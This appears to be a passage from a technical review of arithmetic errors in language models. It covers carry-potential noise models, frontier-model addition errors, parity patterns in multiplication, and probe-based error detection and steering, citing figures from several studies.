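The pattern recurs in other models. The fitted σ is 0.05 for Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers and 0.07 for Gemma 3 4B on 10-digit numbers, with an R² of at least 0.70 for both. The fitted σ grows with the number of addends, to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. When σ is 0.25, the chance of error is 4.6% even at a potential of 0.5. The first and last columns don't follow the curve as the interior ones do.

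The carry potential Φ measures size, as slow waves do. For the hundreds column, σ = 0.05 means a typical error of 5 in the estimated total of the tens and units, or 18° on a circle with a period of 100. The two accounts still predict different mistakes, because a noisy slow wave over whole sums produces errors of ten whether or not a carry is close, while noise in Φ causes errors only near a carry boundary.

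Wen and colleagues found that the model's final-layer states form ten clusters, one for each digit it is about to write. Within each cluster, the states separate by carry. States with the same column sum lie along a path through neighbouring clusters. For example, a column sum of 3 leads to the digits 3, 4 and 5 as the carry goes from 0 to 2. Position along the path follows Φ, and the states for most wrong answers lie between two clusters. The ordering appears in the full 2,560-dimensional space as well as in two-dimensional maps.

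To test whether position on the path affects the answer, the team pushed states along the line from the average correct "4" with a carry of 1 to the average correct "5" with a carry of 2. Two correct states, with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36, needed pushes of about 0.5 and −0.5 to change their digit. Two wrong states, with potentials of 1.96 and 2.00, needed smaller pushes of −0.1 and 0.3.

The result is weaker evidence for a continuous carry estimate than it looks. In the last layer, moving from typical "4" states towards typical "5" states almost inevitably makes 5 more likely, and an answer that was nearly a tie will change easily whatever caused the near-tie. The test confirms that the model was nearly tied between neighbouring digits when it made these mistakes, but a continuous carry estimate is only one possible reason for that.

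A correction experiment by Wen and colleagues gives better evidence about the source of the errors. They trained one probe to read the last digit of the column sum and another to read the carry potential, then replaced the model's digit wherever it disagreed with the combined readings. This gave 86.7% correct digits, about the same as the model alone. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they used the true carry with the column-sum probe, but only to 90.5% when they used the true column sum with the carry probe.

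Most of the remaining errors therefore come from the carry reading. The probe may cause some of them, because a different probe, trained to classify the carry directly, was correct 96.8% of the time, compared with 92.1% for one that estimated the potential.

Wen and colleagues also report that the clusters for 0 and 9 lie at opposite ends of a chain, and they treat this distance as a barrier against slips from 9 to 0. A pure circle of digits, such as Levy and Geva propose, would put 0 and 9 next to each other, but the linear component of a helix would separate them. The clusters were found in the last layer, where states gather around the output vectors of the digits. Circles could still play a part at layer 24 of 36, where the column sum and the carry both become readable.

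Slips from 9 to 0 may also be few because an error is more likely to appear first in the column to the left of the 9, and the experiment stops at the first error. In 256 + 142 = 398, a false carry into the tens would turn the 9 into 0, but the potential of the tens column is 0.8, well below the boundary of 1. The potential of the hundreds column is 0.98, which is ten times closer to the boundary. The same relation holds for any 9 in an answer.

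### Frontier models and numbers of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* tests large models, most of them closed, on sums of two random numbers. It uses 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits and prompts the models for only the answer. Most of the models made a noticeable number of errors by 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually ran a short program and made errors when it skipped the program or miscopied the result.

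Two kinds of error were especially common:

- **Close carry errors.** Reading from the left, the first wrong digit is one too high and the next column totals 9, or it is one too low and the next column totals 10. The total includes any incoming carry. An answer in the thirties to 10 + 19 = 29 counts as a close carry error.
- **Misalignment errors.** The answer begins like the sum of the two numbers with one of them shifted by up to ten places. For 555555 + 123456 = 679011, an answer starting with 567900 fits, because 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. At least the first six digits have to match.

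Close carries and misalignments together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For the other three models tested without code, the share is between 55.6% and 77.5%. Most of Claude's mistakes are close carries, and most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's are misalignments.

Chance can't explain such shares. About 19% of random columns total 9 or 10, and in those columns only one of the nine possible wrong digits would look like a close carry error. Random digit errors would therefore look like close carry errors about 2% of the time. A random answer would match a shifted sum about 0.002% of the time.

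The wave account of short sums has no equivalent of misalignment, which seems to depend partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shift a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, whose tokens are single digits, usually shift it by one. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes, and it is more accurate when the length is a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end.

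Close carries connect these results with the noise model because, when two numbers are added, a column that totals 9 or 10 gives the column to its left a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1. The wrong digit appears in that left-hand column, as Wen and colleagues would expect. *AI-rithmetic* assigns every close carry the same risk of error. This roughly fits the position of the first mistake in sums with exactly 15 close carries, with the best fit for Gemma 3 27B. In the noise formula, however, the risk depends on the digits further right. With σ = 0.05, it is 42% at a potential of 0.99 but under 4% at 0.91. Sorting the published errors by potential would show which description is better.

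No one seems to have published the same breakdown for the frontier models released since then. The nearest recent evidence comes from counting, a different task, where there are clear cases of newer models getting the final digit right but the size wrong. In tests by Dai and Fan, the most common wrong count from Gemma 4 26B, which answers immediately, was exactly ten too low. This error made up 11 of 49 errors when the model wrote digits and 14 of 42 when it wrote words. Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose counts are often 100 too low, was right 233 times out of 240 when asked only for the last digit.

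### Multiplication errors that keep parity

In multiplication, by contrast, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) found in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* that models often predict the first digit of a long product correctly and confidently but get the last digit wrong. This is surprising because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors. For example, 47,382 × 61,954 ends in 8 because 2 × 4 = 8.

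This resembles a final-digit error, but the model writes the last digit after all the others, and part of the difficulty comes from the digits it has already written. When Gambardella and colleagues supplied all the correct higher digits of products of two five-digit numbers, the average probability of the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43 in Llama 2 13B and from 0.22 to 0.55 in Mistral 7B. These probabilities are still low for a digit that can be found by multiplying the last digits of the two numbers.

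Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether the noise model of addition extends to multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits. For Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers, the best-fitting version of the carry formula had an R² of −1.74. It fit worse than a flat line at the average error rate, which assumes that Φ makes no difference and would score 0.

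The formula is harder to apply to multiplication. When a model adds three numbers, the carry potential stays below 3, but for 99 × 99 it reaches 17. The model also has to compute several partial products and add them, and a mistake at any stage can obscure the effect of a close carry. Accuracy still generally fell as the number of carries rose.

When Qwen3.5-2B got a tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote usually had the same parity as the correct one. This was true of 92.7% of its 3,542 tens-digit errors, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. For example, when the correct digit was 4, the model's errors tended to be even digits, such as 2 or 6, rather than odd digits, such as 3 or 5.

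| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The effect in the units column was modest. When Qwen3.5-2B got the units digit wrong, its answer still had the correct parity 89.8% of the time. But three quarters of all the products were even and the model produced even digits more often than odd ones, which alone would make the parity match 79.1% of the time. The tens column has no such imbalance.

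In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, wrong digits rarely had the correct parity, and 64% and 85% of them, respectively, were off by one. An off-by-one error always reverses parity, so the carry errors that dominate long additions can't produce the pattern in the tens column. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the correct product by only 1.1% on average, so the model usually got the approximate size right as well.

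A robust mod-2 feature would explain the errors in the tens digit. If the model keeps a digit's parity but loses its residue mod 5, the wrong digit will still have the right parity. The wave account predicts the same pattern for final digits when only the mod-5 wave fails. But the feature would have to encode the parity of the tens digit itself, because the parity of the whole product depends only on its units digit. Qwen models write one digit per token, so they could plausibly have a separate parity feature for each digit.

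However, Bolton and colleagues looked only at answers, which can't establish which feature produced them. Heuristic neurons that respond to odd and even digits could have the same effect without forming a wave. A feature that tracks the product mod 20 could too, because a number's remainder when divided by 20 determines both its last digit and the parity of its tens digit.

The missing effect in Llama and Gemma is also hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 has three-digit tokens, but inserting spaces to make it read single digits didn't produce the effect. Both models were so inaccurate that they may often have been guessing, which would have left a parity feature little to preserve. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the smaller one was more accurate but kept parity less often, so a strong parity pattern doesn't imply better multiplication. Bolton and colleagues propose testing whether probes can still read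 parity from the internal states when they can no longer read the exact digit, and using activation patching to see whether this information affects the answer.

### Readable residues without longer sums

Better residue features might reduce errors on long numbers. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, strengthened these features and then tested models on sums longer than any in their training.

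Researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on additions of numbers with up to 15 digits. A second version had the same kind of training but also received a code for each number, made of sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten. Extra training objectives pushed this version's internal states to represent properties such as digit position and carries. The researchers then tested whether linear probes could read residues of the sum from the state where the answer begins, using numbers below 1,000.

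| Residue of the sum | Ordinary training | With number features | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| mod 2 | 62.5% | 100% | 50% |
| mod 5 | 25.4% | 95.8% | 20% |
| mod 10 | 12.7% | 84.8% | 10% |
| mod 100 | 1.4% | 9.6% | 1% |

The features made the final digit of the sum far easier to read but barely extended the range of numbers the model could add. The next table shows the share of entirely correct answers, including those of Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on numbers of up to 20 digits.

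| Model | Training | Within trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | With number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | With number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | With column positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Residues mod 10 cover only the last column. A long sum also needs the digits of every other column, the carries between them and the correct alignment of the two numbers. The last row of the table supports this, since column positions helped more than the sines and cosines at the greatest lengths. These positions label each digit with its place in the number and contain no information about carrying. Misalignment is also one of the frontier models' two main errors.

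The probe results leave some doubt. Llama reached 94.4% accuracy on familiar lengths with ordinary training, so it must have been able to produce final digits, even though the probe could barely read them at the start of the answer. The probes also used numbers below 1,000, so they don't show whether the residues stay readable at 16 digits. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't fully show whether a model fails on longer sums because it represents long numbers badly or because it can't carry out the procedure on them.

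In a further experiment, they prompted Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, to add two numbers one column at a time and write down the state after each step. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39% of the sums right this way, compared with 26% when it answered directly and 14% when it planned its own steps. Even with five-digit numbers, only 24 of its 90 correct answers came after a correct series of steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded a 0 at every step and then gave the right total, 96,460.

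## Predicting which individual problems a model gets wrong

If a model adds by combining waves, a wrong answer to 15 + 93 is most likely to be 98 or 118. But we can't predict from this whether a given model will get that sum wrong.

Researchers can predict individual failures before running the model, using the numbers in the problem and what they know about the model. They can also run the model and detect likely errors from the state it has computed. A detector can work well even if nobody knows what causes the errors, so its success is weaker evidence about the mechanism than a successful prediction.

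### Misread operands

Kadlčík and colleagues tested whether arithmetic errors start with badly encoded input numbers. In most models, their sinusoidal probe decodes a few numbers incorrectly. They counted how many wrong answers came from problems containing at least one of these numbers. The additions used numbers from 1 to 499, and the subtractions used numbers from 1 to 999 with the larger number first.

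| Model | Additions wrong | Of these, with a misread number | Subtractions wrong | Of these, with a misread number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.1% | 28.08% | 9.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.3% | 0.36% | 29.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.2% | 0.17% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.6% | 1.42% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.2% | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.0% | 0.01% | 0% |

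These shares mean little without a chance rate. If the probe misreads many of a model's numbers, many of the problems the model gets wrong will contain a misread number, even if the misreading has no effect on the model's answers. Kadlčík and colleagues don't report chance rates, but they list the misread numbers for Llama 3 1B, so we can calculate the rates for that model.

The four numbers are 0, 4, 977 and 999, and only 4 is in the range used for addition. About 0.4% of random pairs of numbers from 1 to 499 include the number 4 (1 − (498/499)²), but 4.6% of the failed additions do. Given its overall error rate of 2.6%, Llama 3 1B therefore gets about 30% of additions that include the number 4 wrong.

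For subtraction, 4, 977 and 999 are all in range, and about 0.6% of the problems contain at least one of them. Only 0.39% of the failed subtractions do, so these numbers are not overrepresented among the errors. Even if all of those failures involved a 4, the model would get only about 3% of subtractions with a 4 wrong. It uses the same embedding for 4 in both tasks, so a badly encoded 4 can't fully explain its errors when adding 4. Comparing 4 with 3 and 5, which the probe reads correctly, would show whether the model is worse at adding one-digit numbers in general.

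The calculation is less precise for the other models because their misread numbers are not listed. The probe would have to misread about 23% of the numbers from 1 to 499 to reach 41.2% by chance in OLMo 2 13B. That is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect accuracy reported for most models. But in Llama 3 3B, three misread numbers in that range would be enough to produce the 1.2% for addition.

We can check OLMo 2 1B differently, because any number it misreads in the addition problems can also appear in the subtractions. If its 39.1% were due to chance, the model would misread about 110 numbers below 500, and at least 21% of its failed subtractions should contain one of them. Only 9.1% do, so chance can't explain both figures. The 0% for Llama 3 8B is weak evidence, because an error rate of 0.01% means only about 50 failed subtractions even if every possible pair was tested.

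Misread numbers help predict addition errors in at least one model, but only to a limited extent. For Llama 3 1B, a rule that flags every addition with a 4 would be right about 30% of the time and would miss more than 95% of the errors.

### Repairing four embeddings

To test whether the embeddings cause the errors, Kadlčík and colleagues changed the four that the probe misread in Llama 3 1B. They kept the probe fixed and used gradient descent to adjust each embedding so that the probe was more likely to read the correct number. This moved the embeddings closer to the wave pattern of the other numbers. The researchers then tested the model on problems with one of the four numbers as an input or as the correct answer.

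The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. This drop is better evidence than the shares in the table because the researchers changed only the embeddings and did not train the model on arithmetic.

Still, about three quarters of the addition errors remained. Kadlčík and colleagues call the scale of the experiment "anecdotal", and four numbers are too few to show how often such a repair would help. They also don't report a control, such as moving the embeddings equally far in a random direction or applying the same procedure to numbers that the probe already decodes correctly. The test mixes problems where the four numbers are inputs with problems where they are answers, so the improvement could come from processing 4 better as an input, scoring 977 better as an answer, or both.

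The wave account would also allow a test that predicts the wrong answers themselves, not only which problems fail. For example, if the probe decoded the embedding of 4 as 14, and the model did the same, the model should answer 103 for 4 + 89 instead of 93. This test requires the probe's incorrect outputs, but Kadlčík and colleagues report only which numbers it gets wrong.

### Steering that needs the right answer

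A model needs more than accurate number embeddings to calculate correctly. Štefánik and colleagues trained sinusoidal probes to read the result from the model's internal states, and found that the probes read the correct result less often when the model went on to answer incorrectly. They concluded that the precision of the wave pattern may determine whether the model is accurate.

In many failures, however, the correct result was readable at some point. The table shows their figures for Llama 3.2 3B.

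| Operation | Model's accuracy | Wrong answers where a probe read the correct result at some layer |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | – |
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% |

The last column counts a success at any layer, which gives the probes many chances. Even so, in 26.1% of the multiplications the model got right, no layer's probe read the correct product. For multiplication, then, finding the right result at some layer doesn't reliably predict whether the model will answer correctly.

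Štefánik and colleagues then tried to correct errors by strengthening the wave pattern. For each possible result y from 0 to 999, they constructed a vector e_y that the probes read as y. Whenever the model gave a wrong answer, they replaced its internal state h at one layer with a mixture,

α·h + (1 − α)·e_y,

where y was the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors in the three models they tested.

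The method needs the correct answer in advance, both to decide when to intervene and to choose e_y. It also supplies that answer to the model, so it can't show that imprecision in the model's own waves caused the error. The reported figures are also upper limits, because Štefánik and colleagues used the best α for each layer, operation and probe.

The result does show that later layers can use the code. The researchers built e_y only to produce the desired probe output, yet those layers often turned it into the correct answer. Vectors from the newer, strictly sinusoidal probe almost always worked better than vectors from the earlier one. The experiment did not include addition, where the models made too few mistakes to correct.

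Bolton and colleagues propose a missing experiment: making the waves more regular without using the correct answer. For example, researchers could move each state towards the number that the probe already decodes from it. If that reduced errors, it would strengthen the case that imprecise waves cause them. If the state already pointed clearly to a wrong number, the change would only increase the model's confidence in that number.

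Štefánik and colleagues also tested an intervention that doesn't require knowing the answer to each problem. They used the probes to find layers that often make a correct result from the previous layer wrong, then removed one such layer at a time. This improved accuracy in four of six cases. Removing layer 4 raised multiplication accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%. In division, each of the three removals eliminated between 27% and 64% of the errors.

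If the intact model's division accuracy was 5.9%, it must have risen to between 31% and 66%. Such a large improvement from deleting a layer suggests that the model often failed at something other than the calculation, perhaps the form of the answer. Štefánik and colleagues caution that the early layers rarely contain a correct result, which limits how widely the method applies.

A method can correct errors without being able to detect them. Agarwal and colleagues reversed wrong minus signs in Llama 3.3 70B by removing one direction from its internal state. When they applied a strong version of this intervention to signs that were already correct, it reversed 131 of 138 minus signs and none of 72 plus signs. The direction represents "minus" whether or not minus is right, so it can't be used to identify which signs need correcting.

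### Detecting errors at the equals sign

The simplest error detector is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Kadlčík and colleagues found that this probability tends to be lower for wrong answers in OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3 1B. The same attention heads were active in successful and failed additions, though the pattern was noisier in the failures. They conclude that failures differ from successes in degree rather than kind, as they would if two candidate answers had nearly equal logits.

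Sun and colleagues built more accurate detectors for Gemma 2 2B. They focused on the hundreds digit, which is wrong in nearly all of the model's errors. They trained two probes at the equals sign, one to read the hundreds digit the model was about to write and another to read the correct one. If the probes' outputs differ, the detector reports an error.

One version uses a circle. The probe multiplies the internal state x by two learned vectors and converts the resulting point to a digit:

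θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x), digit = 10θ/2π.

In the last few layers, this circular probe was about as accurate as more flexible ones, at roughly 92% for the digit the model outputs and over 90% for the correct digit. A probe that fit the digit to a straight line failed. These results are consistent with either a circular code for the hundreds digit or a slow wave over the whole sum.

The second probe's success suggests that the model contains the correct answer even when it writes a wrong one, but the probe might instead be reading the two inputs and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy but could not yet read the correct sum. The probes were therefore probably not doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues favour the cautious interpretation that the late layers contain partial,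 noisy information about the correct sum, and that the probe uses it better than the model does.

The best detectors were about 95% accurate on a test set in which half of the answers were wrong. Errors are much rarer in ordinary use. Gemma gets 1.04% of these sums wrong, or about 104 in 10,000. A detector that catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers would flag about 99 of those errors and about 495 correct answers, so only one flag in six would mark a real error.

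### Transfer to worked solutions

Sun and colleagues then applied the detectors to word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. They kept the problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones, and told Gemma to write each step as an equation. Without further training, the detectors were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the worked solutions. The internal signs of an error are therefore similar in isolated sums and in sums within a longer solution.

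When Gemma could write its steps freely, the best detector was only 72% accurate. It had been trained on isolated sums of numbers with up to five digits. Both test sets had roughly equal numbers of right and wrong steps, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

The detectors also helped the model correct itself, though not often. In a set of 685 steps, one detector flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps. Sun and colleagues added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo each flagged step. With the best wording, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

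*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) maps how a model's internal features influence one another during each reasoning step, and reports that these maps differ in structure between correct and incorrect arithmetic steps. In one example, strengthening a feature for multiplication corrected a mistaken subtraction. The maps come closer to explaining an error than an error score alone does, but they are available only after the model has processed the problem.

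### Signals before the answer

Some probes use the model's state at the end of the question, before it has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged these states separately for trivia questions that a model answers correctly and those it answers wrongly, and used the difference between the two averages as a "correctness direction". They tested it on simple arithmetic questions, such as "What is 5 plus 2?"

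AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The direction had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic in six models, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. Because the direction was learned from trivia, it is very unlikely to describe how a model adds. It may reflect general confidence, since questions that a model answers with "I don't know" lie at its low end. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had a higher AUROC on simple arithmetic, 0.91.

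In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on a model's successes and failures in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based only on the words in the question. But when GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, reasoned at greater length before answering, the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64 while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. With longer reasoning, more of the model's computation happens after the probe's measurement.

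When a model answers a sum in one token, a probe at the last token in the middle and late layers reads a partly finished sum. Predicting an error from that state is therefore different from predicting it from the input, even though the state comes before the answer. Sun and colleagues' detectors were near chance in early layers, although the inputs were already readable by layer 5. The inputs might still predict errors, since similar probes also failed to compute the correct sum, which the inputs determine.

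Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use a known mechanism to predict whether a model's answer to a new problem is correct. They first find the part of the internal state that carries a key intermediate result on problems the model solves. They then copy that part from the run on the new problem into runs on several solved problems. If the answers in those runs change to the model's answer to the new problem, the model is probably using its usual method, and they predict that its answer is correct.

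In one task, the model must judge whether an item costs between two given amounts, and a harder version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. Across five tasks, the method predicted correctness on such unfamiliar inputs better than the model's confidence or ordinary probes did. None of the tasks was addition, but researchers could apply the same test to the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The test would still detect errors rather than predict them in advance, because it needs the model's state on every new problem, but its success would depend on researchers having identified the right mechanism.

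### Predicting from the numbers alone

Wen and colleagues' noise model for long sums comes closer to prediction, because anyone can calculate the carry potential from a problem's digits without running the language model. The noise model gives a risk of error for each column, which is enough to rank problems by difficulty. But with their estimate of the noise for sums of three numbers, the risk never rises meaningfully above 50%, even when the potential is exactly on a carry boundary, so the noise model almost never predicts an error in a particular column.

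If the model always picks its most probable token, it should make the same mistake every time it gets the same problem, apart from small numerical differences between computers. The "noise" is therefore not truly random. It stands for whatever the formula leaves out, and some of that could be measurable.

Errors on short sums could come partly from how the model represents the inputs. Suppose a model's wave with a period of 100 represents 15 at an angle 12° too low and 93 at an angle 8° too low. If the model adds the angles accurately, the sum is 20° too low, which is just past the 18° limit, so the wave account predicts 98 instead of 108. These angles are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones for every number from 0 to 99 and use them to predict the model's answers to all 10,000 sums. No one seems to have published such a test.

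The test could fail even if the model adds by rotating waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J's mistakes arise when it converts the sum into logits, in which case the angles of the inputs would predict little. The pattern of errors would help distinguish this source from faulty input representations, which should cause errors to cluster around particular inputs, such as problems that include 15. Errors from the conversion should cluster around particular totals, so that 15 + 93 and 42 + 66, which both equal 108, tend to fail together.
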